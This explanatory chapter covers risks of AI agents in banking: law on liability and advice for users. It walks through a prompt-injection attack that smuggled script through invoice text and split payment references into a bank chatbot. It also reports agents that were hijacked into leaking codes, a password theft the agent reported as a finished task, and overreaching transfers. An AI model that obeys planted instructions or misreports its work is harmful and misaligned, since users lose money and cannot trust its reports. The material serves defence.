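Bank data can also contain instructions from strangers. In July 2026 the security firm Positive Security was trying out its business bank's new AI chatbot, which could look up transactions and add payees. The firm's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how researchers asked the chatbot to add a payee whose name contained web code. The bank's page ran the code instead of displaying it as text. This is cross-site scripting, an old type of flaw in which an attacker's script runs inside a trusted website.

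The same-origin policy does not stop the script, because the browser treats it as part of the bank's own site. The script could send requests to the bank using the customer's logged-in session. The researchers only used it to fetch the user's email address, but they say a second login factor would have been the only other barrier to emptying the account.

To use the attack, a criminal would need a way to reach someone else's chatbot. The researchers first hid the code and some instructions in white text on a PDF invoice. The attack worked when the user uploaded the invoice and asked the chatbot to add the payee, which is an ordinary request for a business.

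They then tried the reference field of a bank transfer, where the sender can write a short message. The European payment system limits this field to 140 characters and forbids the angle brackets that web code needs. The researchers replaced the forbidden characters with harmless codes, split the text between two transfers of one cent each, and added an instruction to reassemble it. The payment system's filter worked correctly, but when the user asked the chatbot to list the month's transactions, it read both references, restored the forbidden characters and put the rebuilt code in its answer, where the browser ran it.

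The researchers had repeated some of the instructions in the user's own request, so the demonstration didn't quite show that a stranger could do this alone. They did so because they were reluctant to keep sending test attacks through a live banking system. They thought a single transfer might be enough with more work, but they didn't test it.

Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July. The bank fixed it on the afternoon of 15 July by making the page display the chatbot's answers as plain text, which stops the script from running. The chatbot could still follow instructions in a payment reference, perhaps by giving the customer a false answer or proposing a payment.

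Banks often describe their own assistants as safer, and in some ways they are, since the bank controls the permissions and can repair a fault for everyone at once. But the researchers found a serious flaw in this bank's assistant within two minutes of starting to use it. The same text can also reach an outside agent through a read-only connection, because the agent needs to read the transaction list to analyse spending, and anyone who can send the customer a cent can add text to that list.

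A developer could reduce the risk by giving the model only the date, amount and a category for each transaction, and hiding the reference unless the user asks for it. The model would then be less useful for finding a particular invoice. With a system like SPIDES, the bank could also label references as untrusted.

### A credential for one purchase

An agent with read-only access can't pay for anything. Card networks are developing payment credentials with limits, which an agent can use for purchases instead of the customer's card number. In June 2026 Visa agreed to bring its system for agents' payments to OpenAI's models, and Mastercard released Agent Pay for Machines, a service for payments between pieces of software. American Banker gives the example of a small-business owner whose agent buys a web domain and hosting within a budget.

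These systems use tokenisation, which replaces the card number with a substitute called a token. Only the network, or another company that manages the tokens, can match a token to the real card. Whoever manages the tokens can also restrict their use, for example by shop, maximum amount and expiry date, although the available restrictions differ between systems.

Suppose Geoffrey Fowler had wanted Operator to buy his eggs, and had given it a limited credential for one purchase:

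1. In a wallet app, he approves one payment to Instacart of up to $15, valid until midnight. The agent can't press this button, because the approval needs his fingerprint on his phone.
2. The network creates a token and records the conditions.
3. The agent chooses the eggs and submits the token at the checkout.
4. Instacart's payment company sends the token and the total to the network.
5. The network checks the shop, the amount and the time. If they match, it passes the request to the bank that issued the card.
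6. The bank makes its usual checks for fraud and available credit, then approves or declines the payment.

The eggs alone would have been within the limit, but fees and a tip raised Operator's order to $31.43, so the network would have declined the payment at step 5 even if the agent had misjudged the price. If the total had been $14, the payment would have gone through, and the token would then have been useless to a thief.

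The merchant condition also protects against some fake shops. Guardio's imitation Walmart could copy the logo, but the network wouldn't accept a payment to it as a payment to Walmart. If the user had asked the agent to find the cheapest watch anywhere, they couldn't have named a shop in advance, and a fake one could have taken up to the limit. The credential also doesn't check the contents of the cart, so an agent could still buy the wrong eggs from the approved shop for less than $15.

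Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, is designed to record what the user agreed to buy as well as the amount. It uses digitally signed documents called mandates. A user who is present can sign the exact cart, including the items and the price, and could notice a wrong item by reading it first. If the user will be away, they can sign conditions in advance, such as a product and a maximum price, but the agent then decides which purchases meet them.

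A bank can judge a payment made with one of these credentials much more easily than a login with the customer's password. The token can identify the payment as an agent's, and a hijacked agent can spend no more than the remaining limit. But card credentials don't cover transfers between bank accounts, so they wouldn't help with a supplier that accepts only bank transfers.

They also protect the user only if the agent has no other way to pay. Even with a $15 token, Operator could have selected the card saved in Fowler's grocery account and paid the full amount.

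## Who may admit an agent and who bears the loss

The banks that turn agents away have mostly relied on software and contract terms. Amazon instead sued Perplexity in November 2025 because Comet's agent could log in to customers' Amazon accounts and place orders with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The case matters to banks too because it raised the question of whether a user's consent is enough when the site refuses.

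### Amazon v. Perplexity

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise the agent and block it. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Amazon also tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, and sued when neither worked.

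Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. The CFAA required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damage. Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents that can't see Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

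On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's agent out of the store while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she considered it a close question but found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation, whether or not the account holders had given theirs. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold while it heard Perplexity's appeal.

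On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Its reasoning depended on which computer contacted Amazon's. Comet sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and the user's own browser then makes the request to Amazon. Because Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the store. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as calling the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

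The court therefore decided that Perplexity wasn't the one accessing the site, not that a customer's consent overrides a site's refusal. In 2016 the same court had held the company Power Ventures liable for acting on Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The new panel distinguished that case because the earlier judges had focused on authorisation and assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers.

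Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

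Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that a judge had dismissed part of the new complaint but allowed the claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Those claims may have survived because of how the product is designed. On an iPhone, Comet acts through a remote browser, so Perplexity's servers may be contacting Amazon directly, which the appeals court believed they did not do. No court has yet reached a final judgment.

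### What a bank can take from the case

The ruling doesn't require any site to let agents in. In a footnote, the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. After Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse, Amazon blocked the product on 20 September, with a message saying that an unauthorised agent breached conditions Amazon's customers had accepted.

Contract claims can also succeed where hacking claims fail. LinkedIn lost a CFAA argument against hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. A court later found that hiQ had broken the site's user agreement, and LinkedIn won $500,000 and a permanent injunction. Ropes & Gray list trespass and unfair competition as other possible claims.

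A bank would probably find it harder to sue an agent's developer under the CFAA if the agent ran in the customer's own browser than if it ran on the developer's servers. That would put Comet on Windows in a stronger legal position than ChatGPT's cloud browser, although a hijacked agent could do the same damage in either. Courts outside the western states don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's decision, and the panel limited it to the facts of the case.

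The ruling also leaves customers more exposed. Eric Goldman, whose law blog published McCarthy's post, points out that if the user is the one accessing the site, the site may have a claim against the user. A bank would gain little by suing its customers when it can suspend their online access instead.

Developers hoped for help from section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gives consumers a right to their own financial data. The Act defines a consumer to include an agent or representative acting for one, though its drafters presumably had people and companies in mind. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule requiring banks to share data for free with third parties that a customer authorised. Banks sued, and the bureau reopened the rule in 2025 to reconsider who can act as a representative and whether banks may charge fees. In October 2025 a federal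 court in Kentucky barred enforcement of the rule until the bureau finished reconsidering it.

While that order stands, a developer can't use the rule to make a bank cooperate. The 2024 version would also have given agents less than many users want, because it covers balances, transactions and the details needed to set up a payment but doesn't require a bank to let an agent operate its website.

### When US law treats a transfer as unauthorised

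Suppose an agent sends $2,000 from a personal checking account by an ordinary electronic transfer. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, limit the customer's loss only if the transfer was unauthorised. Different rules generally apply to wire transfers and business accounts.

The definition in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, has three parts. A person other than the consumer must have initiated the transfer, that person must have lacked "actual authority" to do so, and the consumer must have received no benefit from it.

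Under the main exception, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the "access device" to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. An access device is a card, code or other means of access that the customer can use to make transfers, so it includes a banking password. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, applies the exception even when the person goes beyond what the customer allowed. If a customer gives a relative their debit card and PIN to withdraw $100 and the relative takes $2,000, the customer bears the whole loss. Under the same commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device by fraud or robbery.

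The customer's share of the loss from an unauthorised transfer depends mainly on how quickly they report the problem. They have two business days to report a lost or stolen access device after learning of the loss or theft, and 60 days to report an unauthorised transfer after the bank sends a statement showing it. The table shows how the limits in the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* apply when a thief takes $2,000 with a stolen password.

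| When the $2,000 leaves | When the customer tells the bank | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the customer learns of the theft | Within two business days of learning | $50 |
| Before the customer learns of the theft | A week after learning | $50 |
| Four business days after the customer learns of it | The next day | $500 |
| Over 60 days after a statement showing an earlier theft that the customer hasn't reported | After the transfer | All $2,000 |

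In the second row, late notice costs the customer more only if money leaves the account during the delay. The CFPB gives an example in which a customer learns of a stolen card on Monday and reports it on Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the customer owes $500. If the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the customer owes $150.

The two days are business days and run to midnight. A customer who learns of a theft at 6 p.m. on Friday has until 11:59 p.m. on Monday to report it if the bank counts Saturday as a business day. The law allows more time for reasons such as hospitalisation or extended travel.

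A bank can't impose any of these amounts unless it has first given the customer certain information, including a summary of their liability and a number to call, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. A bank can also choose to charge less than these maximums.

### The agent misreads the user

In the first version of the $2,000 transfer, the user asks the agent to move the money to their own savings account, but the agent picks a former landlord from the list of saved payees.

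The customer will probably bear this loss, because a bank can argue for that result in two ways. It can say that the agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under the CFAA. In that case the customer, and no other person, initiated the transfer. Or it can say that the AI company initiated the transfer through its software, using access that the customer had furnished. An organisation counts as a person under Regulation E, so the company would be in the same position as the relative with the debit card.

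Software by itself doesn't fit the definition of a person, which covers natural persons and organisations. This doesn't help the customer much, because a refund requires that another person made the transfer, and avoiding the exception requires that the customer didn't give that person access. The customer might argue that the AI company made the transfer but never held the password, which stayed in the browser. That argument is at least possible for an agent in the user's own browser, but it is much harder to make for a remote browser, where the provider's computers store the session cookie.

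Regulation E also lets customers dispute an "incorrect" transfer. But the bank carried out the instruction it received, so the bank didn't make the mistake. The customer can ask the landlord to return the money, and the bank may help by contacting the landlord's bank.

### An attacker hijacks the agent

In the second version, the agent reads a planted instruction and sends the $2,000 to a criminal. This is the hardest of the three to resolve, and the regulation's text doesn't address it.

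The customer can argue that the criminal initiated the transfer. The criminal chose the payee and the amount, had no authority, and had never received access from the customer. If an agent is only a tool, the criminal was using it at that moment, much as a thief uses a stolen card. The commentary on fraud supports this argument, since the customer never meant to give a criminal any control over the account.

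The bank can answer that the criminal never obtained an access device. The customer gave access to an agent, which then went beyond what the customer had allowed, and the commentary makes customers liable when someone they trusted does that. The bank might also compare the hijack to an ordinary scam in which a criminal persuades a customer to send them money. Regulation E generally doesn't treat those transfers as unauthorised, because the customer made them.

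The customer seems to have the better argument when the injection took over the agent completely, as in the attack where a calendar invitation led Comet to open a password vault. Neither the user nor the developer wanted that result. The argument is weaker if the user asked the agent to pay a bill on which a criminal had altered the account number. The user authorised a payment of that kind, and the agent sent it to the wrong person because it used the altered number.

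If the customer wins, they may owe nothing. The $50 and $500 limits apply to a lost or stolen access device, and here the password may never have left the browser. The customer could still be liable for later transfers if they miss the 60-day reporting deadline.

Many of these disputes could depend on what each side can prove. Under the Act, the bank must prove that a transfer was authorised, but its login records would look normal even after a hijack. The customer would therefore need the agent's history, including the page or email that changed the agent's behaviour. Regulation E normally gives the bank ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money.

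### A thief uses a leaked password

In the third version, a fake login page tricks the agent into entering the user's banking password, and a thief later uses the password to transfer $2,000.

This is close to an ordinary password theft, and the law is fairly settled. The thief is someone other than the consumer, who had no authority and obtained the password by fraud, so the limits in the table apply. The customer did give the password to the agent, which a bank might call furnishing it, but that would at most furnish it to the AI company, which didn't make the transfer.

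The CFPB's commentary on Regulation E bars banks from raising a customer's liability limits because of negligence, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. Trusting an agent with a password may be unwise, but it doesn't increase the customer's share of the loss from a theft.

So the customer's protection can depend on what the planted text made the agent do. If the agent leaked the password, the customer probably loses $50. If the agent sent the money directly, the customer could lose nothing or all $2,000, depending on which argument a court accepts.

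### A credit card at a fake shop

Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, and its Regulation Z. If the agent spent $2,000 on a watch at a fake shop like Guardio's imitation Walmart, the payment would be hard to call unauthorised, because the customer asked for a watch.

Under Regulation Z, failure to deliver goods as agreed is a billing error, whether the customer or the agent placed the order. The customer must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. They can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, and the issuer must finish within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days. If a thief uses the card number afterwards, the customer is liable for at most $50 of those charges.

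A debit card gives less legal protection against the same shop. Regulation E gives buyers no equivalent right to dispute goods that don't arrive, although the card networks' own rules often allow a refund. The money has also already left the account.

A billing dispute won't help a customer whose agent bought the wrong thing from an honest shop. Fowler's eggs arrived, so his only ground for disputing the charge would have been that Operator lacked authority to buy them.

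### The UK and the European Union

European law, by contrast, has since 2018 required banks in the UK and the EU to let licensed companies read an account or start a payment from it if the customer explicitly consents. An agent's developer could apply for a licence or work through a company that has one. An agent that logs in with the customer's password does not have licensed status, and the customer may be breaking the bank's terms by sharing the password.

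The UK and EU rules on losses also differ from the American ones. The UK's are in the Payment Services Regulations 2017, and the EU's are in its second Payment Services Directive.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's normal share of an unauthorised payment | $50, rising with late reporting | Up to £35 | Up to €50 |
| Does gross negligence raise it? | No | Yes, to the full loss | Yes, to the full loss |
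| Deadline for reporting | 60 days from the statement | 13 months | 13 months |
| When the bank must act | Ten business days, or longer with a provisional credit | Refund by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects fraud by the customer | The same as in the UK |
| Customer deceived into making the payment | Usually no refund | Refund of up to £85,000 for most domestic transfers | Usually no refund |

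Gross negligence means more than ordinary carelessness. The EU directive's example is keeping login details next to a card, in a form anyone could easily read. A bank would have to prove that giving an agent access was as reckless as that. Its case would be stronger against a customer who had ignored a specific warning than against one who used a popular browser's default settings. A customer who has not acted fraudulently also normally owes nothing if the bank failed to require strong authentication, which means two independent proofs of identity.

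The UK's scam refund scheme began in October 2024. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, and the sending bank can deduct up to £100 from the customer's refund. A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable to the scam. But the scheme covers consumers whom a criminal has deceived into paying. When planted text hijacks an agent, the consumer may know nothing about the payment, in which case nobody has deceived them into making it. The customer would then do better to argue that they never consented, so the payment was unauthorised. If they had read a false bill themselves and asked the agent to pay it, the scam refund should apply.

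EU negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a regulation that would make banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank. That would help a customer who acted on a message like Guardio's fake Wells Fargo email, but it wouldn't obviously cover one whose agent acted on the message without telling them.

Customers have little protection anywhere when an agent makes a simple mistake. If the agent enters the wrong account number and there is no fraud, a UK or EU bank that paid the number it was given only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

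### What the contracts say

Several US banks, including Citigroup and Wells Fargo, have tried to put the risk of using an agent on the customer through their terms. Bank of America tells customers that they are responsible for access they share.

These statements have different effects in the three versions of the transfer. When the agent misreads the user, they mostly repeat what the law probably already provides. When a thief uses a leaked password, they can't remove the customer's protection, because the Act forbids agreements that waive the rights it grants and the commentary forbids contracts that impose more liability than Regulation E allows. A customer who accepted the new terms and reported the theft promptly would still owe no more than $50.

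The terms matter most after a hijack. A bank could point to them as evidence that the customer knowingly furnished access and accepted the consequences. They can't change the definition of an unauthorised transfer, but they might influence a judge deciding whether the facts fit it. They could also discourage claims, because a customer who reads that they are responsible for an agent's actions may not realise that they can dispute the payment.

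If a customer shares a password after agreeing not to, the bank can use its terms to suspend online access or close the account. It still has to apply Regulation E to any money already stolen.

The customer might try to recover the rest from the AI provider, but the provider's contract makes that difficult. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's terms used six months instead of 12. Someone paying $20 a month could claim at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic for the lost $2,000, and only after showing that the company was legally at fault. Consumer law can override these limits in some places, particularly the UK and the EU.

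The Ninth Circuit left room for such claims, saying it wasn't deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for its agent's actions in other contexts, including tort claims, in which a victim seeks compensation for harm. A customer might argue that a developer was negligent to release an agent it knew could be hijacked by planted text. The developer would probably reply that it had warned against this use, as Anthropic does for Claude in Chrome.

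In January 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail financial services, including through agents that act for consumers. The review doesn't change who pays for a lost transfer, and UK banks still have to apply the 2017 regulations, which assume that a person is making the payment.

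## Keeping banking out of the agent's browser

A customer may have to bear the loss when their agent makes a bad payment, so the simplest precaution is never to let the agent use a bank account. Since 2025, developers, security companies, banks and consumer sites have recommended versions of this rule that differ in what they exclude. Anthropic at first enforced the rule in software but has since stopped.

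### Who has recommended it

When Anthropic began piloting Claude in Chrome in August 2025, it blocked the extension from financial services sites. It also advised testers to avoid sites involving "financial, legal, medical, or other types of sensitive information".

By late November 2026 Anthropic had replaced the 2025 version's block on financial sites with a request for permission before Claude opens one. It still prohibits Claude from trading investments and "strongly" advises users against managing financial accounts with the extension. But it has also made logging in easier through an integration with the password manager 1Password, which fills in passwords and one-time passwords without showing them to the model.

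OpenAI never excluded banks from Atlas. In December 2025 it recommended logged-out mode for any task that didn't need the user's accounts, and limiting the agent to the sites it needed for other tasks. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, still online in late November 2026, gives similar advice without mentioning banks. It recommends Atlas's logged-out mode, although OpenAI discontinued Atlas in August.

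Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, went furthest: in December 2025 it told heads of security to block all AI browsers, for banking and everything else. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, its concerns included phishing sites that steal login details, agents that book the wrong flights, and employees who have an agent complete their security training. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* reports that Gartner also described a milder approach, in which a company could assess the AI service behind a browser and teach staff to keep highly sensitive data out of the tabs the AI can read.

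Gartner addressed its warning to businesses, but Thurrott's *Gartner* urged individuals to heed it too. It added that no AI browser automated tasks well at the time, so many people would give up on them anyway. Agents have since become much more capable, so people have less reason to give up on them.

Early advice to consumers was to limit what agents could do, rather than ban them. Five days after Brave published its attack on Comet, Malwarebytes advised readers in *AI browsers could leave users penniless* (2025) not to fully automate high-stakes transactions and to cap what an agent could spend without approval. The University of Sydney (2025) advised Atlas users to think twice before enabling the agent on sites where they handle sensitive information. In September 2026, a group of lenders including NatWest and Bank of America warned about shopping agents. ConsumerAffairs then advised consumers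 to approve every purchase and set firm spending limits, and suggested using a service only for research if it offers neither control.

In October, the banks gave blunter but narrower advice. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) quotes an email asking customers not to share their login details with AI agents and warning that "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access". A Chase spokesperson said customers shouldn't share their usernames and passwords with anyone, according to International Business Times. Taken literally, neither statement covers an agent that never receives the password but can still move money because it works in a browser where the customer has personally logged in.

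Banks have a commercial reason to discourage agents that might move deposits elsewhere. Anthropic advises against using Claude for banking, even though it would benefit from people using Claude for more tasks. But its warnings might also help it resist a claim from a customer who lost money, so they don't show how dangerous the company thinks using Claude for banking is.

### The argument for the rule

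The case for keeping banking away from agents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some attacks and mistakes will get past the safeguards.
2. A loss from a bank account can be large and hard to reverse.
3. The agent saves the user little time.
4. So the user should do the banking.

The first premise is only that some failures will happen, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI denies. The main reason to doubt that this matters much is that attack rates are falling, and none of the red-teamers' attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded with the safeguards on. But those tests didn't cover fake shops or the agent's own mistakes. How much the premise matters depends on how much harm each failure does.

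The second premise is true of only some banking. Checking a balance moves no money, and customers can usually reverse transfers between their own accounts. The law may also entitle them to a refund if money is stolen.

Still, the law helps least when the agent makes the mistake, and a refund can take weeks. TechRadar reports that banks have locked customers out of their accounts after flagging agents' purchases as unauthorised. According to The Paypers, Bank of America is working with agent providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved. These problems are a strong reason to keep agents away from wire transfers and payments to new recipients, but a weak reason to stop them from reading a balance.

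TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* argues that saving a few seconds isn't worth the chance of an expensive decision, though it also opposes a complete ban. That seems right for a user who can pay a bill in three minutes. It is less obvious for people with disabilities, who may gain the most from delegation. Someone who is blind or can't easily use a mouse may need half an hour for the same payment if the bank's site works badly with their software. Without an agent, they may have to depend on a relative or carer, who then sees their finances and could steal from them.

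Other people also seem to value the help. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that 37% of AI "power users" treat AI as their main tool for managing finances and banking. The figure covers only heavy AI users, and much of their use may be budgeting.

Letting an agent make a payment saves the user time worth *vt*, where *t* is the number of hours saved and *v* is the value of an hour of the user's time. Let *L* be the loss if a payment goes wrong and the user can't recover the money. As a rough rule, delegating is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such a loss by less than *vt*/*L*.

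| Time saved, at $20 an hour | Possible loss | Most added risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes ($0.67) | $2,000 | 1 payment in 3,000 |
| 30 minutes ($10) | $2,000 | 1 payment in 200 |
| 2 minutes ($0.67) | $84 | 1 payment in 126 |

Someone who saves half an hour can reasonably accept 15 times as much added risk as someone who saves two minutes. Limiting the possible loss to one electricity bill raises the acceptable risk even more. The formula counts a lost dollar the same for everyone, so a person who couldn't pay the rent after losing $2,000 should accept less risk than the table shows. None of the tests described earlier measures the added risk per payment, so users can't yet check whether their agent is within these limits.

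If an agent made fewer costly mistakes than its user, leaving banking to the user would increase losses. But automatic payments already prevent missed due dates, and an agent with read-only access can point out a forgotten bill without being able to pay it.

Critics of Gartner's advice also doubt that blanket bans work. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called the ban a futile attempt to police a technology that had already spread throughout companies. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, said such bans were rarely sustainable and preferred to assess each AI service individually. A household can enforce a rule more easily than a large company. But if the rule also forbids harmless help, such as having an assistant explain a bill, people may start ignoring it for payments too.

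The argument is strongest for actions that could cost a lot and are hard to undo. For now, this is also a good reason to keep agents off the bank's website entirely, because an agent that can check a balance there can usually send a payment in the same session.

### Four ways to set up the browser

How much the rule protects the user depends on what else the agent can reach. The table compares four setups across three cases. The first is Brave's attack on Comet, in which hidden text led the agent to read a login code in Gmail. The second is Guardio's fake Walmart store, where Comet paid with a saved card. In the third, the agent misreads the user and sends a bank transfer to the wrong saved payee. The results are inferred from how each setup works, not from tests, and they assume the agent's own safeguards fail.

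| Setup | Comet email attack | Fake shop | Mistaken transfer | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the everyday browser | Works if email is logged in | Works with a saved card | Possible while the bank is logged in | Nothing |
| Agent in logged-out mode | Stops at the email login page | Works if the user supplies a card | Stops at the bank's login page | Tasks inside the user's accounts |
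| Agent in a separate profile without banking | Works if email is logged in there | Works if the profile has a saved card | Stops at the bank's login page | Banking tasks |
| Agent in a separate browser without email or saved passwords | Stops at the email login page | Works if a card is saved or supplied | Stops at the bank's login page | Email and most account tasks |

With Atlas gone, the nearest equivalent to logged-out mode is a remote browser in which the user hasn't signed in to any sites. A user who signs in has to clear the saved sessions afterwards to restore that protection.

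A browser profile has its own cookies, extensions and saved passwords. Anthropic recommends using Claude in a separate profile without access to sensitive accounts, such as those for banking, healthcare and government. Its examples don't include email, so a user who followed them exactly could still be logged in to Gmail, the account the Comet attack needed. In Chrome, signing the new profile in to the user's normal Google account would log it in to Gmail and could also bring over saved passwords and cards. The agent will also remain available in the everyday profile unless the user removes its extension there.

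A separate browser keeps cookies apart in much the same way, but also makes it harder to open the bank in the wrong window by accident. Browsers usually store cards separately from passwords, so the user needs to keep both out of the agent's browser. A separate browser on the same computer may still have access to files on the disk, which is how Comet found a file of credentials in Zenity Labs' calendar attack. A browser that runs on the provider's computers doesn't normally have that access.

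Keeping the bank login out of the agent's browser also limits overreach by the agent. *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a hypothetical agent that moves money from the user's bank account because its card has no credit left.

None of the four setups reliably prevents a purchase from a fake shop, because the user wants the agent to buy something and may give it a card. A payment credential limited to one shop and amount would help. Without one, the agent can look for the product, and the user can check the seller and pay.

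### What a ban on banking leaves open

An agent with access to email can reset passwords on other sites, so the mailbox needs at least as much protection as the bank account. The agent can also give someone else access to the mailbox. IT Brew's *AI browsers are here, and so are attackers* describes a demonstration by SquareX, a browser-security company, in which Comet was researching a project and granted a file-sharing app's request to read the user's Google account and email. Such an app can often keep reading the mail after the user closes the browser.

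Shops and delivery services may also store the user's card in the user's account, and deleting the card from the browser doesn't remove it there. An agent logged in to such an account can spend money without access to the user's bank, as Operator did when it bought Fowler's eggs. To prevent this, the user has to log the agent out of the shop or delete the card from the shop account.

Some tax and payroll sites let the user change the account that receives a tax refund or salary, so a hijacked agent could redirect the payment without a banking password. Health portals may contain insurance and identity numbers that a criminal could use to impersonate the user.

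Account numbers also appear in statements, tax returns and scanned checks, which people keep in email and online storage. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, a user asks the agent to summarize unread emails, and one of them contains instructions to forward tax documents to an attacker. In the US, a criminal with an account number and the bank's routing number may be able to attempt a direct debit, which the customer can dispute only after noticing it.

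Even a user who never asks the agent to do any banking can share a bank statement with it by accident. Anthropic warns that Claude takes a screenshot of the active tab when the user opens its side panel. Claude also saves side-panel sessions to the user's history, which can be reopened on other devices. So someone who asks Claude an unrelated question while viewing a statement may leave a copy of it in the conversation.

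Browser restrictions also don't apply to a personal assistant that can phone the bank, as some agents reportedly have.

### Sorting tasks by what could go wrong

A ban on "banking" misses some dangerous tasks and forbids some harmless ones, so judging each task separately may be more useful. The user can consider whether someone could undo a wrong action, how much it could cost, and whether the agent will read text that strangers might have written.

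| Task | Can someone undo a mistake? | Likely size of loss | Exposure to strangers' text | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare electricity tariffs on public pages | Yes, before the user signs up | Small | High | Agent, without logins |
| Explain a bill the user provides | Yes | Small | Usually low | Chat assistant |
| Analyse spending through read-only access | Not if the data leaks | Mostly privacy | Some, in payment references | Agent, without web access |
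| Order groceries | Often | The order, if a limit applies | Moderate | Agent fills the cart, user pays |
| Buy from an unfamiliar shop | Perhaps, through a card dispute | The price, or more if the card details leak | High | Agent researches, user pays |
| Sort or answer email | Not if messages leak | Potentially several accounts | High | User |
| Pay a regular electricity bill | Usually | One bill | Low | Automatic payment |
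| Pay a new recipient or send a wire | Often not | Up to the whole balance | Varies | User |
| Change a password or the account that receives a salary | Sometimes | High | Varies | User |

Users should do a task themselves if a mistake could cost more than they can afford and might be irreversible. This applies even if the agent reads nothing written by strangers, because it can make the mistake without an attacker. When a mistake would cost less or could be reversed, the amount of text the agent reads from strangers matters more. An agent comparing tariffs may open dozens of unfamiliar pages, which is much safer in a browser with no logins than in one with the user's email open.

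Email is the most awkward account to keep out of the agent's browser, since many people want an agent mainly for that. A mailbox usually stays logged in much longer than a bank account, so logging the agent's browser out of email may protect many users more than avoiding the bank's website. Someone who still wants help with email could paste a single message into a chat assistant and send the reply themselves.

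Dividing a payment task between the agent and the user is safe only if the user checks the details that determine where the money goes. Suppose an agent finds a supplier's new account number on a web page, and the user copies it into the bank's payment form. A criminal may have put that number on the page, in which case the user would be paying the criminal. The user should instead take the account number from an earlier bill or a saved payee, and if it seems to have changed, call the supplier on a known phone number.

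If banks restricted agents to a set payee and spending limit, some of these decisions would change, and the user could safely let an agent pay even an irregular electricity bill.

### After suspected misuse

Anthropic tells users to stop a task immediately if Claude starts discussing unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information. But an attack may show none of these signs. In one demonstration, Comet stole a password and reported that it had finished the task. Transaction alerts sent to the user's phone are more dependable because the agent doesn't write them.

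If an agent may have misused an account, the user should take these steps, roughly in this order:

1. Stop the task and turn off the agent. A remote browser can keep working after the user shuts the computer, so the user must stop it through the provider's app or website.
2. Contact the bank or card issuer through its official app or a verified phone number, and ask whether it can stop or reverse the payment. ConsumerAffairs advises describing accurately what the user authorised and what the agent did. The user should also tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission to make transfers.
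3. Save the instructions, the agent's history, any approvals, and the page or email that may have caused the problem. Clearing the browser or deleting the conversation first could destroy this evidence.
4. Secure the email account from a device that the agent hasn't used. This means changing the password, signing out other sessions, and removing unfamiliar forwarding rules, recovery addresses and connected apps.
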